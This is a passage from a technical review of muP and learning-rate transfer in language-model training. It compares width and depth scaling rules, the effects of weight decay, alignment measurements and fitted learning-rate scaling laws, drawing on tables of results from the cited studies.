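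The same reasoning works in reverse, from a large model to a small one. When a standard 6-billion-parameter language model kept breaking down during training, the team converted its settings to a 100-million-parameter model and reproduced the failure there. Retuning the small model solved the problem.

Yang and colleagues excluded dropout and weight decay from the settings that transfer, because the right amount of regularisation depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. They found that learning rates usually transferred across depth, batch size and training time too, but they had no theory to explain this. They also found that the best size for the initial weights changed with depth.

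### A test at 10 billion parameters

Lingle carried out the missing search on large models. The models all had 12 layers and ranged in width from 128 to 8,192. The base rate is the learning rate at width 128, and hidden layers in wider models use a proportionally lower rate.

| Parameters | Loss at base rate 1/256 | Loss at base rate 1/64 | Loss at base rate 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.791 | **3.766** | 3.814 |
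| 40 million | 3.016 | **2.983** | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2.513 | **2.459** | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 2.238 | **2.167** | 2.169 |

The same one of the three base rates was best for every model, although the largest had thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest. But the rates were spaced four times apart, too far to locate the exact optimum, which seems to rise with width. The highest rate was clearly the worst at 2 million parameters and almost tied for best at 10 billion. A finer search confirmed a slight drift. At 10 billion parameters, the two higher rates differed in loss by only 0.002, so a developer would have lost very little by using the small model's best rate.

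Lingle also changed one feature of the models at a time, using widths up to 2,048. Transfer still worked after most of the changes, including batches four times smaller or larger and several newer kinds of layer. It failed when the normalisation layers had trainable gains, although Lingle had followed muP's rule for them. Removing the gains restored transfer and improved the largest models. The usual form of weight decay also prevented transfer from the smallest model, and turning decay off in that model helped.

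Two of the results don't fit the derivation well. Dividing attention scores by √d instead of d prevented transfer, but d was the same in every model, so in theory the two scalings differ only by a constant factor. Transfer returned when Lingle used more precise arithmetic and averaged three runs, which suggests that numerical error and chance caused the failure. Transfer also worked when the output layer started with the standard variance of 1/n, which is too large according to the theory. Some of muP's rules may therefore matter less in practice than the derivation implies.

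### Who uses it

Lingle wrote in 2024 that muP was not yet widely adopted, perhaps because it is complicated to implement and has many variants. Lingle lists several language models whose developers had used it for tuning, including Cerebras-GPT, BTLM-3B-8K, MiniCPM and Grok-1, citing xAI's release repository for the last. The Cerebras-GPT models had up to 13 billion parameters, but their developers used muP only for models of up to 2.7 billion. None of these projects tested whether the transferred learning rate was still the best at around 10 billion parameters.

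The evidence about OpenAI's own models is indirect. *Tensor Programs V* has ten authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, and Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a blog post about the research, describes the experiments as a collaboration with OpenAI researchers. So people at OpenAI knew the method and had tried it on a 6.7-billion-parameter model by 2022, but this doesn't show that the company used muP for any model it released later.

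Other developers fit a curve to the best learning rates of smaller models and extrapolate it, as DeepSeek did in 2024. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) compares muP-based transfer with direct searches on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Simon and colleagues count transfer from small to large models among the early practical benefits of deep learning theory.

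### Two limits for depth

Large models are usually deeper as well as wider, and the original theory keeps the depth fixed. A transformer is a residual network, so each of its L blocks adds a correction F to the hidden values h:

h ← h + L^(−α) F(h)

The exponent α sets how much each block's contribution shrinks as the network's depth L grows. Before training, the contributions have random signs and add up to about √L × L^(−α), which stays bounded if α is at least 1/2. The changes from training add up without cancelling, so each block's change must be of order 1/L. Adam's learning rate can stay constant as depth grows if α = 1, but it has to fall as 1/√L if α = 1/2.

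These two choices lead to different infinite-depth limits and different advice. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) found that α = 1/2 was best for networks whose blocks contain a single layer, partly because it lets different layers learn more varied features. For blocks with more layers, such as those in transformers, the paper reported fundamental limitations in every possible infinite-depth limit.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for α = 1 and call the resulting parameterisation CompleteP. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two weights, w₂w₁. When both weights change, the block's output changes by

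L^(−α) (w₂Δw₁ + w₁Δw₂ + Δw₂Δw₁)

The learning rate rule makes each Δw of order L^(α−1), so the first two terms are of order 1/L for either value of α. The last term is of order L^(α−2), so its size relative to the others is L^(α−1). With α = 1/2, this ratio is 10% at 100 layers and goes to zero as depth goes to infinity. In that limit, each block becomes linear in its own weights, much as a very wide network does in the kernel regime. With α = 1, the last term stays comparable in size to the others at any depth.

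When a network grows from 2 layers to 128, CompleteP divides each block's output by 64 and keeps the learning rate unchanged, while the other rule divides both by 8. Dey and colleagues tested both rules on transformers in this depth range, along with muP and the standard parameterisation. The best learning rate and initial weights stayed the same across depths only with CompleteP.

They then trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding and output layers. The table gives the loss on new text.

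| Shape | muP without depth scaling | α = 1/2 | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

By their estimate, CompleteP matches muP with 12% less compute at 32 layers and 34% less at 179. All the models used settings tuned at two layers, so part of the saving arises because muP's settings are wrong for deeper networks. A developer who retuned a muP model at its full depth would save less by switching. The rule with α = 1/2 did worse than not scaling for depth.

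In *Spectral Condition for µP under Width-Depth Scaling*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why the two limits disagree. A block with a single layer has no Δw₂Δw₁ term, so any α of at least 1/2 satisfies their conditions, and choosing one requires a further criterion. With two or more layers, keeping that term at full strength requires α = 1. In their experiments with small GPT-2-style transformers, settings transferred reliably with α = 1 but often failed to transfer with the rule for single-layer blocks.

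### Other optimisers

Zheng and colleagues derive their rules from the largest factor by which each weight matrix can multiply the typical size of a vector's entries. When only the width changes, muP requires this factor to stay of order 1 for every weight matrix and every update to it.

Their condition gives the same rule for Adam as before. If all the entries of an n × n update have size η and their signs line up with the input, the update can stretch a vector by a factor of ηn, so η must be proportional to 1/n. Muon, a newer optimiser, turns each update into an approximately orthogonal matrix, which stretches a vector by a factor of about 1 at any width. In its basic form, Muon therefore needs no 1/n correction for square hidden matrices. Versions that rescale the update by matrix size need a different rule. Zheng and colleagues derive rules for several versions of Muon, for Shampoo and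 for six other optimisers.

Similar reasoning may explain why Google could train its T5 models using Adafactor with the same settings from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, whereas OpenAI had to lower Adam's learning rate for larger versions of GPT-3. Some optimisers, including Adafactor, scale each update in proportion to the overall size of the weight matrix. *Tensor Programs V* calculates that their learning rate should fall only as 1/√n, compared with 1/n for Adam.

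### Hybrid models

Some recent language models combine transformer blocks with state-space blocks, which process text in order and summarise it in a fixed-size memory. The mathematical framework behind muP doesn't cover some of the operations in state-space blocks, so other researchers derived special rules for state-space models.

In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared these rules with plain muP on seven architectures at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. With plain muP, the same base learning rate was best in all 21 cases. With the special rules, the best rate changed with width in all six architectures that contained state-space blocks, and in the standard parameterisation it changed in all seven. Most of these runs were short and used a small dataset. The learning rates tested were also about a factor of three apart, so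 small shifts in the best rate would not have shown up. The best rate also transferred with plain muP on Nemotron-H, a hybrid that NVIDIA had developed by tuning each size separately.

Falcon-H1, a family of hybrid language models with up to 34 billion parameters, has 35 separately tuned multipliers. According to Seo and colleagues, its developers used them to improve stability and performance, not to transfer learning rates.

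Developers often test a muP implementation by checking that the values inside the network stay the same size as it gets wider. Every parameterisation, including plain muP, failed this check in the hybrids. Seo and colleagues suggest that transfer works anyway because muP keeps the size of each update constant relative to the weights, while Adam evens out the large differences in gradient size between the two kinds of block. The hybrid results are good evidence that the rule is useful, but they don't support the infinite-width argument for it, because that argument doesn't apply to these models.

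## Does muP work for the reason its theory gives?

The derivation of muP makes three assumptions, which Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, state explicitly:

- The number of training steps stays fixed as the width goes to infinity.
- Each weight update is fully aligned with the layer's inputs, so its effects on a neuron add up without cancelling.
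- The dataset stays the same size as the network grows.

Ordinary training of language models violates all three. Kalra and Barkeshli trained networks with widths of 128 to 2,048 for 10,000 steps, so even the widest had far fewer neurons per layer than training steps. Developers also train larger models on more data, commonly 20 tokens per parameter. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so a model twice as wide gets about four times as many tokens and, at the same batch size, four times as many steps. Small deviations from the limit therefore have more time to accumulate in the widest networks, which ought to be closest to it.

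muP's rule of scaling Adam's learning rate for hidden layers as 1/n, where n is the width, depends on the alignment assumption. The terms of an update add up on the input that produced it, but most of them may cancel on a different input. Only measurements on real networks can show how much they cancel.

### How much does an update change a layer?

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, made these measurements on language models with the LLaMA architecture and up to a billion parameters. For a layer with weights W, inputs X and an update ΔW, they split the relative change in the layer's output into two factors:

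‖ΔW X‖ / ‖W X‖ = (alignment ratio) × ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The last factor is the relative update, the size of the update as a fraction of the weights. The alignment ratio is

[‖ΔW X‖ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖X‖)] / [‖W X‖ / (‖W‖ ‖X‖)]

It is 1 if the update, for its size, affects the inputs as strongly as the existing weights do.

The contributions of random initial weights largely cancel, so the second bracket starts at about 1/√n. The first bracket doesn't depend on n if the update is fully aligned. The theory therefore predicts a ratio of about √n, or 45 at a width of 2,048. In a network 16 times as wide, the ratio should be four times as large, so the relative update must be a quarter as large. Dividing Adam's learning rate by 16 achieves this at the start of training, because the initial weights are four times smaller.

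The networks behaved this way only briefly. The ratio soon fell to about 1 at both width 128 and width 2,048, and halfway through training it was close to 1 in every layer. If the ratio doesn't depend on width, the relative update shouldn't either, but muP's rule makes the relative update four times too small in the wider network.

### Two kinds of weight decay

In many training runs, weight decay corrects this error. Standard weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ now stands for the strength of the decay. When muP lowers η for a wider network, the decay gets weaker too. Independent weight decay keeps ηλ the same across widths, which amounts to raising λ whenever muP lowers η.

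Updates make the weights larger and decay makes them smaller. In a simple model, Adam changes each weight by about η, and the update as a whole is perpendicular to the existing weights. The typical size ρ of a weight then changes at each step according to

new ρ² = (1 − ηλ)² ρ² + η²

The two effects balance when ρ² is about η/(2λ), which makes the relative update η/ρ about √(2ηλ). The table applies this formula to settings that Kosson and colleagues used.

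| Network | η | λ | ηλ | Relative update at balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 128 | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 4% |
| Width 2,048, standard decay | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1% |
| Width 2,048, independent decay | 0.0005 | 1.6 | 0.0008 | 4% |

Standard decay produces the fourfold reduction that muP prescribes. Independent decay leaves the relative update unchanged, so it eventually overrides muP's scaling. Several groups had already found that muP transfers learning rates well only with independent decay. Kosson and colleagues believe they were the first to point out that this contradicts the theory.

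The next table gives the best base learning rate in their main experiment, which trained every model for 20,000 steps.

| Width | Independent decay | Standard decay | No decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 512 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

With standard decay, the best learning rate rose eightfold. The explanation predicts a shift in this direction, though restoring the original relative update would take a 16-fold rise. But the lowest losses at width 2,048 were nearly identical, at 2.801 with independent decay and 2.798 with standard decay. A developer who searches for the best rate at full size could therefore use either, but the choice matters when predicting that rate from a small model.

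The ratio also fell to about 1 without weight decay, so weight decay doesn't cause the loss of alignment. The learning rates still transferred to some extent. Without decay, the weights keep growing until they consist mostly of accumulated updates. The weights and each new update are then both proportional to the learning rate, so the learning rate cancels out of the relative update.

In the most direct test, Kosson and colleagues held the size of the weights fixed, so that the learning rate set the relative update throughout training. According to muP, the best relative update at width 2,048 should be a quarter of the best one at width 128. The best value shifted roughly as predicted in runs of 100 steps, but hardly moved in runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps. The alignment assumption therefore seems to hold at the start of training but not for most of the rest.

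### Why alignment fades

Kosson and colleagues attribute the loss of alignment to large batches. Take a neuron with n inputs, trained by plain gradient descent on a batch of B unrelated tokens. The update is an average of B contributions, one from each token. On any given token, that token's own contribution changes the neuron's total by an amount proportional to n, because it adds up n squares. Each of the other contributions adds about √n with a random sign, so together they add about √B × √n. The interference is therefore larger than the token's own contribution by a factor of

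√(Bn) / n = √(B/n)

With a batch of B = 1,048,576 tokens and a width of n = 2,048, the factor √(B/n) is √512, or about 23. Infinite-width theory keeps B fixed while n grows, so the factor goes to zero in the limit. At this batch size, the width would have to be about a million for the factor to fall to 1.

Once interference dominates, the update acts on the inputs much like a random matrix. Its alignment then falls as 1/√n, as the initial weights' alignment does, so the ratio between the two no longer depends on width.

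Real tokens are not unrelated, and early in training their gradients agree more. Let s be the squared size of the average gradient divided by the average squared deviation of individual gradients from it. For a single neuron, Kosson and colleagues derive

update alignment ≈ √(1/n + 1/B + s/(1 + s))

With s = 0.1, the alignment is nearly the same at width 128 (0.31) and width 2,048 (0.30), consistent with muP's assumption. With s = 0, it falls fourfold between those widths, from 0.088 to 0.022. So even with a huge batch, the assumption can hold at first and then fail as the gradients of different tokens become less similar.

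### Replacing muP with warmup

Developers usually warm up training by starting with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually. Combining muP with independent decay has a similar effect. In the example above, the wide network starts with a learning rate 16 times lower than it would have without muP, and its relative updates reach full size only after its weights have shrunk. Kosson and colleagues conclude that this extra warmup is the only practical benefit of muP's learning rate scaling in long runs.

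To test this, they removed the scaling and tried several kinds of warmup. All the runs included an ordinary linear warmup, lasting 10% of training unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Method | Best rate, width 128 | Best rate, width 512 | Best rate, width 2,048 | Loss at width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muP, independent decay | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.792 |
| No muP | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2.785 |
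| No muP, linear warmup over 50% | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2.808 |
| No muP, extra exponential warmup | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.808 |
| No muP, extra warmup shaped like the effect of decay | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.800 |

Both kinds of extra warmup start the widest network at a sixteenth of the usual learning rate, and both restored transfer. They were slightly less stable than muP at high learning rates, and the exponential kind has a length to tune. A longer linear warmup didn't help, perhaps because it raises the rate too quickly at the start.

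The second row weakens the case for both muP and its proposed replacement. Without either one, the best learning rate only halved as the width grew 16-fold, and the widest model had the lowest loss in the table. The differences in loss are small and may be due to chance. Still, in this experiment muP mainly improved stability and removed a twofold error in the predicted learning rate.

In image-recognition ResNets trained on ImageNet, the extra warmup wasn't needed. The learning rate again transferred better across widths with independent weight decay than with standard weight decay, but the best rate shifted under both. Kosson and colleagues still consider muP with independent decay a valid method and dispute only the explanation for why it works.

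### Sixteen versions between SP and muP

Kalra and Barkeshli looked for the explanation in a different part of the network. They identify four differences between the standard parameterisation (SP) and muP under Adam: the learning rate of the embedding layer, the learning rate of the normalisation layers, the initial variance of the output layer, and the scaling of attention scores. The hidden layers' learning rate is not a difference, because they scale it as 1/n in both. In SP every layer shares that rate, so the embedding layer's learning rate also falls, unnecessarily, as width n grows.

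Switching each of the four differences on or off gives 16 combinations. Kalra and Barkeshli trained GPT-style models with each one, at eight widths, eight strengths of weight decay and 20 learning rates. They compared the combinations on three measures:

- The prediction error measures how badly a smooth formula fits the loss as a function of width and learning rate. If it is large, small models are a poor guide to large ones.
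- The robustness exponent κ describes what happens to the cost of a slightly wrong learning rate, relative to the remaining benefit of extra width. This relative cost grows as n to the power κ, so a negative κ is good.
- The loss gap is the difference between the loss a combination would reach at infinite width, by extrapolation, and the best such loss among the combinations.

The exponent κ equals α − 2β + γ. The gap between the best loss and its limit shrinks as n^(−α), and the gap between the logarithm of the best learning rate and its limit shrinks as n^(−β). The sharpness of the loss curve around the best learning rate changes as n^γ.

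SP did better than expected. Its κ was −3.5, compared with −2.6 for muP, and its loss gap was only slightly worse. But its training was unstable near the best learning rate, which made its prediction error about three times muP's. Giving SP a constant embedding learning rate removed the instability, and SP then matched muP on all three measures. When Kalra and Barkeshli made muP's embedding learning rate fall as 1/n, muP became unstable too.

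The other changes mattered less or had mixed effects. The initial variance of the output layer made little difference in SP. A constant learning rate for the normalisation layers made SP much less stable, but lowering their learning rate in muP had almost no effect. Changing only the attention scaling made transfer fragile, raising κ to 0.5 in SP and 0.9 in muP. Width theory can't explain this result or Lingle's similar one, because in both cases the attention heads were the same size at every width.

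The embedding learning rate mattered most early in training. When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered it partway through a muP run, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and the increase was largest when they lowered it early. Raising it early in an SP run removed the instability. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, keeping the first layer's learning rate constant also removed most of the drift in the best learning rate.

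Surprisingly, training one layer too slowly makes the whole network unstable, and Kalra and Barkeshli don't explain why. At lower learning rates, SP trained stably but ended with a higher loss. A slow embedding layer may make a higher overall learning rate worthwhile, which would push the other layers close to their stability limit. The experiments used one dataset, models of up to about a billion parameters, and a single run for each setting.

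This result supports muP's theory more than it might seem to. muP keeps the embedding learning rate constant across widths because an embedding is looked up rather than summed over n inputs, and that argument requires neither full alignment nor an infinite limit. If Kalra and Barkeshli are right, most of muP's advantage over SP comes from the part of the derivation with the weakest assumptions.

### Where the two explanations conflict

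The benefit of a constant embedding learning rate and the harm from standard weight decay could both be real, because the two teams mostly studied different layers and each held fixed what the other varied. Kosson and colleagues kept the embedding learning rate the same at every width, even in the runs they describe as having no muP scaling, so their experiments can't show the benefit of keeping it constant. Kalra and Barkeshli lowered the hidden layers' learning rate as 1/n in every run and scaled weight decay to keep ηλ constant, as independent decay does, so their experiments can't show the harm from standard decay.

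Kosson and colleagues call independent weight decay a central mechanism of transfer, but Kalra and Barkeshli report that very stable parameterisations transfer reliably without any decay, and that decay alone can't make the most unstable ones do so. In their fixed-length runs, decay often made the loss more predictable but also increased the loss gap. Kosson and colleagues can partly account for transfer without decay, since relative updates become similar across widths in that case too, but this explanation weakens the claim that decay itself is central.

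Neither explanation fully covers training when the data grow with the model. Kosson and colleagues trained every width for the same number of steps. When Kalra and Barkeshli used 20 tokens per parameter and kept ηλ constant, muP's best learning rate fell as the width grew, and stronger weight decay made transfer less robust. Making ηλ fall as 1/n² reduced the drift but changed the shape of the loss curves. Independent weight decay may therefore be the right rule only when every width is trained for the same number of steps.

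Both teams found that the start of training matters a lot. When warmup took up 1% to 5% of training, Kalra and Barkeshli's muP runs were too erratic for the learning rate to transfer reliably. At 10%, the curves became noticeably smoother. muP's derivation doesn't include warmup.

### Transfer without muP

Yang and colleagues had presented muP as the only parameterisation that allows transfer across width. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, tested this on tens of thousands of transformers, at 14 widths and with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They gave the embedding, hidden and output layers separate learning rates, each scaling with its own power of the width.

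With Adam and these separate rates, the best base learning rate scaled as n^−0.05 in SP, n^−0.02 in the NTK parameterisation and n^−0.06 in muP, so a 16-fold increase in width lowers it by at most 15%. In a fourth parameterisation, mean-field, the best rate changed more with width, probably because the gradients became too small for Adam's usual numerical settings. The table gives the loss of the largest models, each at its best base rate.

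| Parameterisation | One learning rate | Separate rates | Separate rates, tuned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| NTK | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 |
| muP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |

SP with separate learning rates did best, and its 15.3-billion-parameter model beat the muP model with 26.8 billion. Everett and colleagues argue that the GPT-3 experiment in *Tensor Programs V* favoured muP because only the muP model had separate learning rates and tuned constants.

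The winning version of SP uses the same learning rate rules as muP, but its initial output weights are larger than muP allows. According to muP's theory, this should make the output grow as √n once training begins. Everett and colleagues found no harm from these larger weights at any size they tested, which agrees with Lingle's result and with Kalra and Barkeshli's. Leaving aside Muon and other optimisers, muP's learning rates therefore have much better support than its rule for the output layer.

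Everett and colleagues also measured alignment, expressed as a power of the width. In a sum of 4,096 terms, an exponent of 0.5 means that the terms cancel as random numbers would, so the sum is about 64 times a typical term, while an exponent of 1 means full alignment and a sum 4,096 times a typical term. The exponent for hidden layers never exceeded 0.8, which corresponds to a sum about 780 times a typical term. The output layer's exponent exceeded 0.9 early in muP training, then fell to a moderate level.

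Despite this, learning rates derived from full alignment transferred better than rates derived from no alignment. When no alignment was assumed, the best base rate fell roughly as n^(−0.6) in SP, the NTK parameterisation and muP, so the assumed scaling was clearly wrong. Kosson and colleagues suggest a possible reason, at least for runs without weight decay like these. If instability in the first steps limits the learning rate, the best rate depends on the alignment during those steps, when it is still high.

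### Why SP tolerates large learning rates

Infinite-width theory also seems to underestimate standard parameterization (SP) with a single learning rate. For plain gradient descent, it predicts that training diverges as the width n grows unless the learning rate falls at least as fast as 1/n, and that at such rates features stop changing in the limit. In practice, the best rate often falls only as about 1/√n, and wide SP networks do learn features.

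*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) traces the discrepancy to the loss function. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to an output is the output minus the target. If the output is 1,000 and the target is 1, the gradient is 999, and the next update makes the error even larger. Most classifiers and language models instead use cross-entropy, which first turns the outputs into probabilities. Its gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, so it never exceeds 1 in size, however large the output is.

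With cross-entropy, training can therefore stay stable while the outputs grow with the width n. Haas and colleagues proved that this happens when the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/n but at least as fast as 1/√n. At exactly 1/√n, the hidden layers keep learning features at full strength in the infinite-width limit, although learning in the first layer still fades. With this scaling, a network 16 times as wide has a quarter of the learning rate and outputs about four times as large.

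In fully connected networks trained on images, the highest stable learning rate fell as predicted, roughly as 1/n with the squared loss and 1/√n with cross-entropy. Haas and colleagues also predicted that the choice of loss would matter less in muP, which keeps the outputs from growing, and their experiments confirmed this. The infinite-width analysis was therefore useful once it included the right loss function.

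They also tested the version of SP that Everett and colleagues recommend. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and synthetic data, its best learning rate fell as width increased. So this version's success on language models doesn't show that muP's smaller output weights are unnecessary everywhere.

### Three ways to measure alignment

Haas and colleagues found that alignment hardly depends on width, even after about 2,000 batches. Kosson and colleagues measured something different, so their findings do not necessarily conflict with this one, though they appear to.

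| Study | What it compares with the layer's inputs | How it measures the matrix's size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | all the weights | sum of squared entries | partial alignment that changes during training |
| Haas and colleagues | total change since the start | largest possible stretch of a vector | little dependence on width |
| Kosson and colleagues | latest update | sum of squared entries | depends on width after the start |

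Measured alignment depends heavily on how the size of a matrix is defined. For example, an orthogonal n × n matrix leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so its alignment is 1 at any width by the measure Haas and colleagues use. The square root of its sum of squared entries is √n, so its alignment is 1/√n by the measure Kosson and colleagues use. An update that acts in many unrelated directions can likewise look fully aligned by the first measure and unaligned by the second.

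For Adam, the sum of squared entries is the more relevant measure of an update's size, because Adam fixes the typical size of each entry. If its updates come to act in many unrelated directions, entries of the same size stretch the inputs less, and a learning rate that falls as 1/n becomes too small. Muon directly controls how much its updates stretch the inputs, and Kosson and colleagues suggest that such optimisers could avoid much of the problem.

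### Other explanations of transfer

Some researchers explain transfer through the curvature of the loss. The largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate. In a bowl-shaped loss with sharpness S, gradient descent becomes unstable above a rate of 2/S. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, found that in muP networks the sharpness reaches a level largely independent of width and stays there for the rest of training. In SP and the NTK parameterisation, the sharpness of narrow and wide networks moved apart, and learning rates did not transfer.

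This is good evidence for muP because it covers the whole of training, which the derivation does not. It does not explain why the sharpness stays the same. The contrast with the other two parameterisations may also depend on how their learning rates scale, since Everett and colleagues achieved transfer in both by giving each layer its own rate.

Theorists have proved transfer in simple cases, which Kalra and Barkeshli review. For a linear network with two layers of weights and a single training example, muP's training equations don't contain the width, so transfer is exact. Soufiane Hayou (2026) proved transfer for deeper linear networks whose input and output layers stay fixed at their initial values. For the first training step, the proof shows how fast the best learning rate approaches its limit as width grows. For any later fixed step, it shows that the best rate converges, but not how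 fast, and only if there is a single best rate. The proof assumes a fixed input layer, so it can't explain the benefit that Kalra and Barkeshli attribute to training that layer quickly. In May 2026 they still described a proof for general networks as an open problem.

Yang and colleagues left open why the best learning rate settles while the loss is still improving with width. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) compare how fast the two converge as the width n grows, and call transfer fast if, in Kalra and Barkeshli's notation, α is at most 2β. The factor of two arises because the loss is roughly quadratic around the best rate, so an error of n^(−β) in the rate raises the loss by only about n^(−2β). If α and β are both 1, making the network ten times wider reduces the remaining benefit of width to a tenth and the extra loss from using the wrong rate to a hundredth. A developer can then tune a small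 model and still gain from training a larger one.

Kalra and Barkeshli extend this criterion to cases where the sharpness of the loss curve changes with width; they require κ to be negative. In their fixed-length experiments, both muP and SP met this condition. Fast transfer can therefore explain why a small model's learning rate is good enough for a large one, but not why muP is more reliable than SP.

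## Do rules derived from limits beat tuning and fitted scaling curves?

A learning rate found on a small muP model usually works better on a large model than one copied from a small standard model. But developers who don't use muP can do better than copying by searching for the best rate at full size, or by measuring how the best rate changes across several small models and extrapolating. A rule derived from a limit is useful only if it costs less than these alternatives or produces a better model.

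### Fitting a curve to small models

To fit a learning rate law, developers train models with different numbers of parameters N on different numbers of tokens D, and try many learning rates for each combination. If the best rates lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, they follow a power law, which developers can extrapolate using only two or three constants. The models generally use the standard parameterisation.

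DeepSeek published such a law in 2024 with its model DeepSeek LLM. The learning rate η and the batch size B (in tokens) depend only on the training compute C, which is roughly proportional to N × D:

η = 0.3188 C^(−0.125), B = 0.2920 C^(0.327)

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, treated N and D separately. They trained 3,700 language models, using nearly a million GPU hours, and arrived at what they call the Step Law:

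η = 1.79 N^(−0.713) D^(0.307), B = 0.58 D^(0.571)

Researchers tested the Step Law by training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens 120 times, with different settings. The Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest, compared with 0.93% for DeepSeek's law. For this model, the Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens, while DeepSeek's law gives about half that rate and a batch of 1.8 million tokens.

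Part of the difference comes from the learning rate schedule. Li and colleagues lower the rate to the same very small value at the end of every run. Most earlier laws assume that it ends at a fixed fraction of its peak, which lowers the best peak rate. The Step Law also worked for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with errors within 0.5%. For training data with up to 57% code, errors were within 0.25%. Li and colleagues list the law's lack of a theoretical derivation as a limitation.

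### The risk of extrapolating

The smallest model used to derive the Step Law had about 60 million parameters. In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) tested the law on models with 0.26 to 2 million parameters. It overestimated the best learning rate in every case, by a factor of 2.4 to 6.6 and typically about 4. A law of the same form fitted well after they re-estimated its constants from 815 runs. Model size may not be the only cause of the error, because they also used simple children's stories and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens.

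Developers of large models extrapolate in the other direction. Romanyukov and colleagues mention that DeepSeek validated its law on models with 7 and 67 billion parameters. But *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best learning rate for large models and long runs was higher than a straight line fitted to the smaller runs would predict. The tested models had 22 to 707 million parameters and were trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens.

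They measured this error by the extra compute needed to reach the loss that the best learning rate would have given. In the worst case they list, the predicted learning rate raised the loss by only 0.0066, but making up the difference took 17% more compute. By that standard, the 0.93% error of DeepSeek's law is large, since it is about 0.02 at a loss of 2.

The next table gives the extra compute for their largest model, trained on 100 billion tokens. The column headings give the compute used by the small-scale search as a share of that used by a full-size search.

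| Extrapolated quantity | Small runs varied | Extra compute, 21% search | Extra compute, 38% search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | data | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| Learning rate | model size | 7.9% | 1.5% |
| Effective learning rate | data | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Effective learning rate | model size | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The effective learning rate is the distance the weights' direction moves in one step, much like the relative update that Kosson and colleagues measured. It followed a straighter line than the ordinary learning rate. Yang and colleagues attribute the bend in the ordinary rate's line to weight decay. The weights take time to reach the size at which updates and decay balance, and they take longer when the learning rate is low. In long runs of large models, where the best rate would otherwise be very low, a somewhat higher rate shortens the time needed to reach that balance.

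Fitted laws resemble muP in that developers can turn any of them into a parameterisation whose best settings stay approximately constant, as Kalra and Barkeshli point out. In muP, the exponents come from an argument about width, so they require no training runs, but they may be wrong for a particular model. Fitted exponents reflect the model and data that produced them, and Kalra and Barkeshli warn that they may fail in other settings and that finding them takes a lot of compute. The muP search for GPT-3 took about 7% of the compute of the target run. The search for the Step Law took far more compute, but anyone whose training is similar enough can reuse the result without repeating the search.

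### A direct comparison

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* compares a fitted scaling law with muP on mixture-of-experts models. To fit the law, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters at up to seven learning rates, for about 120 billion tokens each. They extrapolated the losses to 500 billion tokens and found that the best rate was proportional to N^(−0.22) D^(−0.35), where N is model size and D is the number of training tokens. For muP, they searched for the learning rate and initial weights on a model with 2 billion parameters.

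They then trained target models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The models with the fitted learning rate did better on tests of general knowledge throughout training. After a final phase on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while the muP model of the same size scored 42.2% and 40.6%.

This muP recipe did lose the comparison, but that is weak evidence about muP's rule for width. The smaller target model was a widened version of the muP search model with twice as many parameters, so it was only about 1.4 times as wide. A wrong exponent could make little difference over such a small increase in width. The recipe also included separate rules for weight decay and training length, and either could have caused the worse result. The fitted law also had less far to extrapolate, because the largest model used to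 fit it had 3 billion parameters.

The team's other experiments are more informative. Giving the embedding, hidden, output and routing layers their own tuned learning rates hardly improved on a single well-chosen rate. muP's theory predicts that the values inside the standard networks will grow with width, but they did so only after the researchers removed a layer that normalises the queries and keys in attention. Newer architectures may therefore already prevent some of the instability that muP was designed to avoid. Everett and colleagues did find that separate rates helped in ordinary transformers, so the benefit may depend on the architecture.

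### Training length, batch size and weight decay

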